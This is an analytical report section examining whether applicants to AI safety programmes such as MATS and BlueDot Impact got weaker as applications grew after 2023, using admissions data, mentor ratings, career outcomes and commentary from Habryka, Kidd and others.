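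McAleese's list is less useful for dating the growth, because it gives only a founding year and a single staff estimate for each organisation. A curve drawn from it rises only when an organisation is founded, so it misses a team that grows from five people to 30. The founding dates are still informative about non-technical work. About 195 of the 489 people were at organisations founded in 2023 or later, and 85 of those worked at three government bodies: the European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the growth in this part of the field came from governments hiring staff, who may never have applied to a training programme.

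By McAleese's totals, the field grew by about 230 jobs a year. MATS alone received about 2,750 completed applications across summer 2025 and winter 2026, or about twelve for each job added across the field. Counting vacancies left by people who quit would lower that ratio, while counting the many jobseekers who never apply to MATS would raise it. Jobs outside research were also competitive, and Kidd put the hiring rate for operations jobs at MATS at about 2%.

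### What the counts can't show

Application counts overstate the number of people applying, because someone who tries five programmes in spring and again in autumn adds ten to the field's total. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 26% of its summer 2026 applicants had applied to the programme before, which leaves about 1,630 first-time applicants. The earliest cohorts can't have had many repeat applicants, so the number of new people grew more slowly than the number of applications. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

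Applying has also become easier. MATS (2026) shortened its form for summer 2026, and most people needed only an hour or two to complete it. Language models can now draft the answers, although MATS forbids this and monitors for it. When applying takes less time, people with a small chance of success have more reason to try, so the number of applications can rise even if no more people are interested in AI safety.

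As the selection formula implies, a falling acceptance rate doesn't by itself show whether the people admitted are better or worse. Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors. In summer 2023, the overall rate was 15%, but individual mentors accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants. The mentor who accepted nobody had found no application good enough.

In summer 2026, an automated screen meant to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard let through 90% of MATS applicants. This is some evidence against a flood of hopeless applications, although the standard may have been very low. The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, then apparently fell to 8% in summer 2026. A change in how MATS recorded education is a more likely explanation than a real drop, because the education levels listed for that last cohort add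 up to only 75% of applicants, compared with almost everyone in earlier cohorts.

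## BlueDot's records: how course participants from different sources performed

*Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) compares people who came to one BlueDot Impact course on AI alignment through the field's own networks with people who came through mass channels. The course began in March 2024. Jones analysed the records for BlueDot, mainly to help himself and a colleague decide whom to accept next time. BlueDot also expected possible funders to read the analysis, but much of what Jones found is unflattering to the organisation.

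Most people who took an introductory course in 2024 were newcomers, whether they heard about it on LessWrong or from an advert. These records can therefore help show whether people drawn in by publicity did worse than people drawn in by forums and friends, but not whether either group did worse than the participants of 2022.

### What counted as a strong participant

Jones counted participants as strong if BlueDot had given their application its top rating, "strong yes", if BlueDot had rated their final project "high-quality", or if their discussion group's facilitator had named them as especially promising. A high-quality project had to be novel, clearly communicated, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. Jones also recorded which participants were "highly engaged", meaning they missed at most one session.

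He called these measures "highly lossy proxies for impact". One participant, who worked in national security, did an interesting project but couldn't share it. A couple of others, including people already in senior roles, skipped the project to do more important work.

The measures also overlap. BlueDot based most admissions decisions on three open questions, which favour people who write well, and then marked projects partly on communication. A "strong yes" alone was also enough for someone to count as a strong participant before attending a session.

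This undermines one of Jones's findings. Applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants, and he took the gap as a sign that the ratings were somewhat predictive. But neutral applicants had one fewer way to qualify as strong, so they would be underrepresented even if BlueDot had assigned the ratings at random. Suppose the ratings predicted nothing, a fifth of participants had a "strong yes", and 17% of participants at every rating qualified through their project or facilitator. Neutral applicants would then be only about 13% of the strong participants.

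### How well admissions ratings predicted results

Checking the ratings against what people did later is a fairer test. Facilitators recommended 11% of the "strong yes" participants and 5% of the others. A gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if ratings and recommendations were unrelated (p = 0.04). The two groups were almost equally likely to produce high-quality projects, at 14% for "strong yes" participants and 12% for the others. The "strong yes" group was slightly less likely to be highly engaged, at 28% against 30%.

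Jones suspected from interviews that two effects were cancelling out. The best applicants were keener to get into AI safety but also busier, and some felt they were already doing a project at work. The comparison also covers only people BlueDot admitted, so, as with a fellowship's scores, it probably understates how well the ratings work across all applicants.

Jones thought BlueDot had probably also rejected some applicants it should have accepted. When he checked a few rejected applicants some months later, he found some who were seriously trying to enter the field or had already done so. But BlueDot couldn't simply have accepted more people, because the number of places depended on how many facilitators it could find.

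### Results by source

BlueDot asked applicants where they had heard about the course, but didn't use the answer in admissions unless an applicant also mentioned it when answering the main questions. The table gives the results Jones reported. A dash means he gave no figure.

| Source | Accepted | High-quality project | Highly engaged | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | – | – |
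| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | – | – |
| Web search | – | – | – | 7% |
| Rational Animations (YouTube channel) | 15% | some | 45% | 9% |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | none | 33% | 33% |
| Whole course | – | 12–14% | about 30% | 17% |

Applicants who came through a personal recommendation were also roughly 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as other applicants. They made up about 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted.

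If acceptance rates reflect applicants' quality, the mass channels brought in a much weaker pool, as MATS had predicted for its own advertising. But acceptance also depends on fit. Jones thought BlueDot may have accepted more people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours because they already shared its way of thinking about AI safety and had considered how they might contribute. In April 2026, when its Frontier AI Governance course was rejecting about 75% of applicants, BlueDot said most of those it rejected weren't bad candidates but had applied to the wrong course.

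The results for Rational Animations fit Ryan Kidd's argument about filtering. The applicants were weaker than average, but the few whom BlueDot admitted had the best engagement on the course, and some did high-quality projects. BlueDot had made its assessments more efficient and was happy to keep receiving these applications. It was equally strict in selecting applicants from the LinkedIn adverts, but a third of those admitted dropped out, and none counted as a strong participant. Perhaps someone who has watched several videos about AI risk is more interested than someone who has clicked on an advert, but these numbers are too small to establish that.

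### How few people these percentages describe

Jones warned that few people came from the LinkedIn adverts, but didn't say how many participants each source supplied. Some of the numbers can be estimated from his percentages. Assuming a standard test, a gap between 11% and 5% gives a p-value of 0.04 if the course had roughly 350 participants. For Rational Animations, 45% and 9% match five people and one person out of 11, or the same proportions of 22 or 33. Rational Animations and four other sources together supplied about 5% of accepted participants, or about 18 people, so Rational Animations most likely supplied 11, and the best engagement rate on the course may come from five people.

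The two figures of 33% for the LinkedIn adverts fit any number of people that is a multiple of three. If there were nine people, each with a 13% chance of producing a high-quality project, they would produce none about 29% of the time. The LessWrong result of 30% could be luck or a real difference, depending on the size of the group. An average group of ten would produce three or more high-quality projects about one time in eight, while an average group of 27 would produce eight or more only about 2% of the time. Even the result for 27 people would be weaker evidence than it looks, because Jones examined many sources and one of them was likely to stand out by chance.

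LessWrong readers may also write in a way that BlueDot's judges reward. Jones suggested that they did well because many people on the forum are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. The strong participants' applications that he reviewed were all clear and direct. People in the field often tell BlueDot that they look for good writing when hiring, but a good engineer with a dull write-up might be just as useful and would do worse with the judges. Jones proposed using language models to score old applications for writing quality, then testing those scores against some outcome other than projects.

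### Career stage

Doctoral students did best on projects, with 27% producing high-quality ones, while postdocs and professors did worst, at 6%. Since professors have usually done far more research than doctoral students, the project rating probably reflects free time as well as ability. Jones also pointed to doctoral students' flexible schedules.

Working professionals had the best attendance, averaging 7.6 sessions and 1.8 absences. Undergraduates averaged 5.9 sessions and 3.2 absences. School pupils averaged only 4.5 sessions, even though BlueDot had set a very high bar for them and tried to select for commitment. Participants from richer countries were more likely to count as strong, which could reflect education, money or a better internet connection.

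So a change in who applies could shift these averages without any change in talent. If publicity brought in more undergraduates, attendance would probably fall. If it brought in more professors, attendance might stay steady while the share of good projects fell.

### The next course and better adverts

Project results improved in the next alignment course, which ran from June to October 2024. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. (His March figures by admissions rating imply 12–14%, so he probably counted participants slightly differently.) Half of participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023. If BlueDot had rated the same share of submissions high-quality as in March, 21% of participants would have submitted one, so a little under half of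 the improvement came from more people submitting projects.

Submissions rose when dilution should have lowered them, but the course had changed too. BlueDot Impact described the project phase of February 2023 as "totally unstructured and not helpful". In June 2024, participants stayed in the same groups throughout, and BlueDot gave them templates for proposals and write-ups, required more peer feedback and publicised the marking criteria earlier. Jones had planned for admissions to favour doctoral students and good writers, the people most likely to do well on projects. BlueDot also formally hired judges for the first time, which could have changed the marking standard.

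His qualitative judgements were mixed. Participants learned about alignment techniques very well, but they often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, which Jones and some facilitators blamed partly on the course. Research taste improved, but for most people only from "poor" to "okay". BlueDot had considered admitting only people who were already strong in critical thinking, writing and research taste, but relatively few applicants were. That suggests many applicants in 2024 were weak in the qualities employers found hardest to get, though it doesn't show that earlier applicants were any better.

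The adverts also brought in better applicants. BlueDot stopped advertising to university students and aimed mostly at software and machine learning professionals. Jones's cost figures imply that it accepted about 33% of applicants from LinkedIn adverts, up from 14% in March, and about 40% of those from Twitter adverts. It accepted nobody from Reddit adverts. BlueDot Impact said LinkedIn applicants were slightly better than those from other sources and had a higher acceptance rate, but the implied rate for Twitter was higher. The numbers of applicants may have been small, and BlueDot sometimes credited a source with a fraction of an applicant.

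A rate that more than doubles in one round probably reflects targeting more than the kind of person who uses LinkedIn. The labels are also imprecise. BlueDot traced at least 32% of the applicants who wrote only "LinkedIn" to its paid adverts (Jones, 2024, *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*). BlueDot published its analysis of the June adverts before the course had finished, so there are no figures for how many of the people those adverts brought in dropped out or did good projects.

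What an advert offers also seems to matter. BlueDot Impact reported that about 15% of the people it accepted onto its August 2024 governance course came through paid marketing. An advert promoting the course certificate cost the least per application but had one of the worst acceptance rates. Outside BlueDot, Gergo reported in *Gergo's quick takes* that some people his local group recruited through adverts had become engaged and seemed promising, though he admitted that such judgements are open to bias.

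### What happened to graduates

BlueDot also traced the 342 people it had admitted to its alignment course in early 2022, before ChatGPT, by searching their public profiles and writing and sending them a survey. It estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full time by early 2024. Twenty people who entered the field had expressed no interest in such a career before the course, and BlueDot thought most of them would not have entered it otherwise.

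The 2022 result is a useful baseline from before the surge, but BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a matching two-year figure for the March 2024 course. It claims on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist with no stake in them, found that BlueDot didn't define an impactful role or give a denominator or method for the figure. The 25% can't be compared with the 2022 result anyway, because six months is much shorter than two years and an impactful role may not be a full-time job in AI safety.

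None of the 17 programmes had published results for a comparison group. Thomas-Walters suggested comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. That would help show whether a course changes careers, which is hard to judge from graduates alone. She quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's courses, as saying that people take them "because they're already interested in the topic". But this comparison wouldn't show whether 2024 applicants were weaker than 2022 applicants.

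### BlueDot in 2025 and 2026

BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that the organisation trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had trained more than 10,000 by 2026. Some of them took its biosecurity courses. As at MATS, the biggest jump came after 2023. BlueDot's advertising must account for some of it, since BlueDot did not advertise at the start of 2023. BlueDot has now raised $71 million, so it has more reason than it had in early 2024 to present its graduates favourably.

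Admissions seem to have become stricter. BlueDot rejected about a quarter of applicants to its 2022 course, but by April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of applicants to its introductory AGI Strategy course. It looks for people who are already taking action, and complains that dozens of applicants in every round give "apply for fellowships" as their plan. It has also rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications. The two rejection rates come from different courses with different criteria, so the increase doesn't show that applicants got worse.

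The best recent projects are competent small studies. In one from January 2026, Ivan Wiryadi took classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect high-stakes conversations, and tested them on conversations translated into Indonesian. On one model, their average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. BlueDot chose this project as outstanding, so it is weak evidence about the average graduate. The average project would also be hard to compare with those of 2024, because participants in the project stage now go through a further round of selection. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, people apply for that stage separately after finishing the course.

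## MATS's records: selection scores, mentor ratings and careers across cohorts

MATS is the field's best-documented fellowship. Its records include ratings from experienced researchers who supervised each fellow for about two months, and BlueDot has nothing comparable. The published ratings begin with the summer 2023 cohort, which applied after ChatGPT's release. The ratings can therefore show whether fellows got better or worse as applications grew, but not how any of them compare with the fellows of 2022.

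### Who wrote the 2026 analysis?

The admissions figures come mainly from MATS (2026), the unsigned set of 31 analyses that also supplied the later applicant counts. It is published outside MATS's own website, but it uses applications, test scores and mentor ratings that must have come from MATS. One part, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, mentions that "Sanyu" re-ran some of the data, and MATS's staff page lists Sanyu Rajakumar as the person who runs its application process. At least one staff member therefore probably helped, but it is unclear whether MATS endorses the conclusions.

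An AI agent probably did much of the work on these analyses. The methods notes in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cite "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which usually holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The written conclusions also contradict the tables beside them. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that mentors almost never wanted applicants from the lowest-scoring tenths of the final pool, but its table shows that they ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest.

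Nobody seems to have checked the text carefully, so the tables are more trustworthy than the text. They could still contain errors, since a bug had silently emptied several columns before the author caught it.

### Admissions in summer 2026

Until 2026, each mentor or group of mentors mostly reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed everyone centrally first. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose a research track, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. It then scored the rest. On the empirical track, which most people chose, the score was:

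score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose Ruth, the engineer who wanted to measure the politeness of chatbots, had applied that year and scored 2 out of 4 for research skills, 4 for both kinds of engineering, and 3 for mathematics and soft skills. Her technical execution score would be 3.8. If her experience were only distantly relevant, her research skills would count as 1.2 and her total would be 2.38. If it were directly relevant, her total would be 2.78. For comparison, the 87 people who completed one of the later work tests averaged about 2.7.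 Ruth would lose points for her lack of research experience, but not for her weak grasp of why AI might be dangerous. MATS assessed applicants' ideas about reducing the risk separately.

The 600 or so highest scorers reached the last stage, along with others MATS added by special routes. They applied to particular mentors, and many took another test. About 394 people took a test designed to measure research taste and about 82 took a policy-writing test, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS made offers to those near the top of the rankings and put about 63 others on a waiting list.

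### Did the scores predict whom mentors wanted?

Among the 1,683 people who applied to the empirical track, applicants ranked by at least one mentor had higher scores than applicants ranked by none in 82% of pairwise comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This result is partly circular, because the score helped decide which applicants reached the mentors. Among the 791 who did reach them, the figure was 68%.

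The score also missed people. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who had failed the central review but had trained with the mentor Neel Nanda. Mentors ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's own selection process. The group is tiny, but a mentor who has watched someone work knows things an application form doesn't show.

Some applicants cheated on the research-taste test and got high scores, but mentors rarely ranked them. Applications with more machine-written text also seemed to do worse. These results bear on Oliver Habryka's fear that applicants will learn to fake every sign of talent. The later stages stopped most of the applicants whom MATS identified as cheats, but the figures can't include anyone who cheated without being noticed.

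A more independent check comes from a five-hour take-home research engineering task that the large group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere set applicants. The task was designed without reference to MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and task scores for the 87 people who finished the task. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had passed several earlier selection stages, so the correlation across all applicants was probably higher.

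### Did they predict how fellows performed?

The 2026 analysis came too early to compare the summer 2026 fellows' scores with their mentors' ratings, but it does compare earlier fellows' applications with the ratings they received. In the table, numbers in brackets are counts of fellows. The middle column gives the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model could account for using everything from the application, such as test scores, education and reviewers' marks. The next column estimates how much a model of that size would seem to account for if none of that information were useful.

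| Cohort | Coding test and mentor rating (correlation) | Variation explained by application | Expected by chance | Research-plan grade and mentor rating (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | −0.11 (57) | 8% (57) | 9% | 0.23 (72) |
| Summer 2025 | −0.18 (70) | 34% (67) | 14% | 0.11 (98) |
| Winter 2026 | 0.02 (71) | 26% (55) | 17% | 0.06 (86) |

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the 8%, 34% and 26%. The chance figures assume that the model used five pieces of information about each fellow in winter 2025 and nine in the later cohorts, as its description suggests. On that basis, applications did not predict later ratings in winter 2025. In the next two cohorts, a standard correction for chance leaves about 23% and 12%, which correspond to selection accuracies of roughly 0.5 and 0.35. In the earlier worked example, which used these two accuracies,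 a larger applicant pool helped at 0.5 but gave no net benefit at 0.35.

Accuracy would be higher across all applicants, but fitting the model's weights to the ratings also inflated it, since MATS didn't have those ratings when it admitted people. Chance could easily produce a fall from 0.5 to 0.35 in groups this small, so the fall is very weak evidence that gaming had made selection worse.

MATS has also switched to automated scoring, and it is unclear how well the new scores predict mentor ratings. Human reviewers' marks explained 16% and 18% of the variation in mentor ratings in the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts, while a simple version of the automated system explained 5% and 6%, about what chance would give. The full system may do better, but nobody had tested it on those cohorts.

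### The coding test

MATS used the same commercial coding test for all three cohorts in the table. People with high scores were more likely to get in, but MATS found that they didn't earn better ratings afterwards. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between scores and ratings is about −0.09, plus or minus 0.14. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

That recommendation may go too far. A mentor who accepts someone with a poor coding score has usually seen some other strength, while an excellent coder can get in with fewer other strengths. The weaker coders who get in therefore tend to be stronger in other ways, so the test can look useless among those admitted even if it would predict performance well across all applicants.

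The same trade-off may explain why fellows with high coding scores got lower ratings for "mission alignment", meaning how strongly they wanted AI to turn out well. The correlations were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, or about −0.25 combined, which is too large to be due to chance. If coding skill can make up for weaker commitment at admission, some people like Ruth will get in. The fellowship published no such figures for earlier cohorts, so these correlations can't show whether such people became more common after 2023.

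### Research plans and publications

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares mentor ratings with the grades for the research plans that fellows write partway through the programme, and finds the weak correlations in the table's last column. The correlations between the grades and whether fellows later published were even closer to zero, at 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. No published test compares the grades with admission scores.

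If two assessments of the same person barely agree, at least one is a poor measure of overall quality, or they measure different things. For example, a good engineer may write a poor account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In summer 2023, fellows lost the most marks in the plan's sections on the danger from AI and how to reduce it, although some neglected the plan because they already had funding or their mentors told them to get on with their research.

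MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports models that could tell a fellow who later published from one who didn't 72% to 78% of the time. These predictions may look better than they are, because each model was tested on the same people used to build it, in groups as small as 21. The best single predictor was having published before.

### Mentor ratings since 2023

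For summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues asked mentors to rate fellows from 1 to 10 on questions that roughly match the four meanings of quality. Fellows averaged 7.0 for technical skill, where 5 meant average for a researcher in the area. They averaged 7.1 for taste, where 7 meant that a fellow could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. Their lowest average was 6.7, for knowledge of the main organisations' research agendas, which is only a rough proxy for understanding the case for existential risk. Their highest was 8.9, for motivation.

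Later mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. The table averages the four scores in each case.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (older questions) | not given | 7.4 | not given |
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2025 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

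The ratings show no decline. The last increase, of 0.36 points, is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but MATS warned that it had measured the cohorts with different instruments. The number of fellows had also grown since 2023, so MATS was finding more people whom mentors rated about as highly as earlier fellows.

This is reassuring only if mentors meant the same thing by a 7 each year. They may compare fellows with others they have supervised recently, in which case the average would stay near 7 whether fellows improved or got worse. Mentors also seem to give one overall verdict rather than four separate ones, as MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation. A fall in understanding could therefore go unnoticed if fellows became better coders at the same time.

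The winter 2023–24 retrospective used a more concrete standard. Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation. Repeating those questions every year would allow better comparisons between cohorts than marks out of ten, although the standard for a job offer also changes over time.

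### What changed between cohorts

MATS asked mentors whether each fellow's research should continue, in much the same words in summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, and the average answer was 8.1 both times. But 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new. Mentors also had a reason to be generous to fellows they liked, because MATS used mentors' endorsements to decide who got a funded extension.

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take about 80. MATS chose mentors partly by asking experts about the applicants' research directions. Better mentors might give fellows higher ratings because they improve fellows' work, or lower ratings because they are harder to impress.

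The projects also changed. About a fifth of summer 2023 projects involved mechanistic interpretability. In the next cohort, 52% of presentations involved interpretability in general, a slightly wider category, according to Rocket and colleagues. MATS then decided to reduce that share and to support mentors in AI governance. Governance and interpretability researchers may have quite different ideas of what "domain skill" requires.

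Mentors gave 94% of the fellows they assessed in summer 2023 at least 7 out of 10 for continuing their research. But in the retrospective on that cohort, the organisers said they expected that some fellows would never do research useful enough to justify mentoring them, and thought that MATS could have identified these fellows from their applications.

### Education and commitment

Between summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, the share of fellows who had a doctorate or were studying for one rose from 23% to 28%, a difference of roughly four people in cohorts of about 60. The share who were students of any kind rose from 30% to 48%, so fewer fellows in the second cohort had finished their education. For later cohorts, MATS has published the education of applicants but not of fellows.

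Some evidence also suggests that many early fellows were committed and didn't come mainly for the pay. In the survey that led MATS to cut its stipend, 35% of former fellows said they would have come without one. However, they answered after learning how useful the fellowship was, and the survey missed people who never joined because the stipend was too low.

### Publications and the passage of time

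Among alumni whose last programme was winter 2023–24 or its extension, 65% had at least one recorded publication. The share was 76% for summer 2024, 77% for winter 2025, 59% for summer 2025 and 14% for winter 2026, also including any extensions. The sharp drop at the end is mostly because later fellows had less time to publish. By May 2026, the summer 2024 fellows had had about two years, and the winter 2026 fellows only about six months.

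In the earlier figures, the oldest cohort did worse than the next two, even though it had more time to publish. This is modest evidence against a decline between early 2024 and early 2025. The gap could be due to chance, since the oldest cohort has only 51 people. It could also reflect larger research teams, which put more names on each paper, or a shift towards projects that are quicker to publish. The figures don't measure the quality of the papers.

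### Where alumni went

There are two figures for how many MATS alumni went on to make AI more capable. One is about 2% of alumni, and the other is one for every eight who work on safety. If about 80% work on safety, the second figure implies that 10% work on capabilities, so the 2% probably covers only those at the leading AI companies. The broader figure is better for judging commitment, because someone who makes AI more capable at a smaller company has also left safety work.

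Low response rates limit what surveys of alumni can show. In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes answered its survey, or 46% of those eligible. Of these, 68% had published alignment work, most often as a post on LessWrong. The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 voluntary responses, 106 of which MATS could match to a cohort with application data. The employment figures look wrong. Among the 18 respondents whose last programme was the summer 2025 extension, 94% reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. The categories may overlap, but it is hard to believe that all 18 worked at a leading company, especially so soon after the fellowship.

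The other answers are more plausible. Thirty-two respondents said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said it had got them a reference from a mentor. As MATS became better known, its name on a CV probably became more valuable, so a recent fellow could get a better job than an equally able fellow from 2022.

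### More jobs or better people?

Employers were also hiring more, as McAleese's estimates show, and some new ones appeared very quickly. The organisations that fellows said they wanted to meet at the winter 2023–24 career fair included government bodies that hadn't existed at the time of the summer fair. If employers need twice as many people, they will hire some they would previously have rejected.

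Funding could have the opposite effect. Over the winter 2023–24 programme, more fellows came to see funding as an obstacle to a career in alignment, while most other obstacles became less common. In the 2025 survey, 18 of the 20 respondents from the two 2023 cohorts had received funding after MATS, compared with seven of the 33 from summer 2025. The later group had had little time to apply for grants, and more of them may have gone straight into jobs, so these figures are weak evidence about the fellows' ability.

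Telling whether the people or the job market had improved would require a test whose standard stayed fixed. The take-home engineering task could be that test if its designers kept it secret, left it unchanged and gave it to a random sample of applicants each year. It would measure only one kind of skill, but a fall in the average score would be hard to attribute to mentors' leniency or a shortage of jobs.

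## What insiders say about those who entered

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka claimed that MATS fellows had been getting worse for several cohorts, while Ryan Kidd said they had been getting better. They argued in the comments under Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*, and former fellows and mentors joined in. Much of the argument was about whether fellows understand the case for existential risk, which MATS's records measure poorly.

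### The exchange between Habryka and Kidd

In response to Kidd's remark that MATS had raised its standards with every programme, Habryka wrote that it was "very very obvious" to him that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in order to run larger cohorts. By his account, half of the people finishing the programme couldn't really say why AI might be an existential risk, and they lost interest when anyone brought up AI strategy. He granted that they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they were obviously worse contributors to the field.

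Habryka didn't say how many fellows he had talked to or how he had met them. Even if he had raised the subject with ten randomly chosen fellows from the summer 2025 cohort of 98, and five had struggled, the share in the whole cohort could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all consistently risen, though he had no plots ready. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. But he agreed that fellows had changed. He would bet that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow spent far more time on machine learning experiments than on reading about strategy, and he thought this was good. MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows took part.

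Kidd's evidence is hard to check. In figures MATS published later, the average mentor rating was flat between summer 2024 and summer 2025. That average includes knowledge and motivation, so the technical ability Kidd was describing could have risen even though the average did not. Coding scores and placements are weak evidence of how good fellows are, for the reasons already given.

Habryka found the mentor ratings the most interesting of Kidd's measures and wondered whether MATS could plot them separately for each mentor. Separate plots would be a better test because they would help distinguish a change in the fellows from a change in who was rating them. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who wanted little besides machine learning skill, and had learned to find people who had it. Kidd said this was basically correct. He said more and more mentors cared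 mainly about the ability to carry out research, which he regarded as a strength of the programme. He also said that most of the technical mentors Habryka admired seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

Habryka agreed that people can often learn these things on the job, but he was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also thought that large organisations, which recruit from MATS, create pressure to produce "line-worker" talent rather than future leaders. Fellows can do good work on a mentor's project without knowing which problems matter most, but they would have to decide that themselves if they later ran an organisation.

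He then narrowed his claim, saying that he had been thinking of the people he would want to hire at Lightcone, and that he felt a lot less strongly about how much the field as a whole needs people who care about existential risk. This is a weaker claim than saying that recent fellows are obviously worse contributors to the field.

### Others who met the fellows

One commenter who took part in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 MATS cohorts (4.0 and 8.0) guessed that quality had gone down slightly. In their view, the 2023 cohort had a few very impressive people and the 2025 cohort had fewer like them, but the 2023 cohort also had more very incompetent people.

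The fellow called Habryka's claim about existential risk "sadly somewhat true". Some people in the 2025 cohort seemed never to have thought about the subject, though most were very concerned. In a poll, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Buying the book shows interest, but it doesn't show that the buyer could explain the argument.

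Both cohorts applied after ChatGPT's release, so comparing them can't show whether the 2023 surge lowered quality. The fellow also had two more years of experience by 2025, which probably made other people's work seem less impressive and their mistakes easier to spot, so the reported drop in incompetent people is more convincing than the reported drop in outstanding ones.

When the fellow later repeated these points in a separate post, a commenter offered a possible explanation. The commenter thought early fellows had engaged with an obscure subject, while later ones got in for their coding skills. The early fellows may therefore have been slightly worse on average but more varied, and so may have included more of the very best. The commenter called this 80% armchair reasoning.

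Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose an earlier cohort of 60 people has an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a later cohort of 98 has an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The later cohort is better on average, and 9% of its members score below −1, compared with 20% of the earlier one. But the earlier cohort would have about three people above 2, while the later one would have about two, despite being much larger.

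A MATS mentor also criticised recent work. After walking around the poster session at the end of the latest programme, the mentor thought a large majority of the projects were fairly "shallow" investigations. The mentor blamed career incentives more than ability, because fellows benefit most from projects with results that employers can easily recognise, even if mentors want them to spend their time thinking. For the next cohort, this mentor had picked people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship in much the same way and thought it had helped, though it produced little except some blog posts.

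This was a quick look at posters from one cohort, so it doesn't show a decline. The mentor and Habryka also wanted different things, so a programme could satisfy one and disappoint the other. The mentor cared less about whether researchers worry about existential risk than about whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works.

Another commenter claimed that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment. Kidd said this referred to two mentors, both of whom did important research, and that a committee of experts and feedback from past fellows had informed the decision. The commenter confirmed that he meant those two and said he didn't know the details. He called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but still thought most of the field works on the wrong problems. His broad claim turned out to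 concern only two mentors once somebody asked about it, and nobody questioned Habryka's figure of one half in the same way.

### Other explanations for a fall in understanding

If fellows did come to understand existential risk less well, weaker newcomers are only one possible cause. A commenter suggested that the earliest cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. On this account, most of those people had already taken part by the time the cohorts grew, so later cohorts had to rely on people who had discovered the subject recently.

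Suppose there were 100 such people at the start, and 15 more each year. A programme that admitted 60 people a year and gave them priority would fill all its places with them in the first year, 55 in the second and only 15 in the third. The share of fellows with a long-standing interest would fall from 92% in the second year to 25% in the third, even if newcomers were as able as ever. The commenter offered this explanation as a guess, but it is plausible, and it doesn't require a surge of public attention. The surge might have helped to replenish the pool, since someone who became interested in early 2023 had been interested for two years by summer 2025.

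The choice of mentors could have had a similar effect. If mentors mostly want people who can run experiments, they will reject some applicants who understand the risks well but code badly. One applicant with no doctorate or coding skills wrote in the thread that it was hard to find mentors who would give someone room to think, because most seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses.

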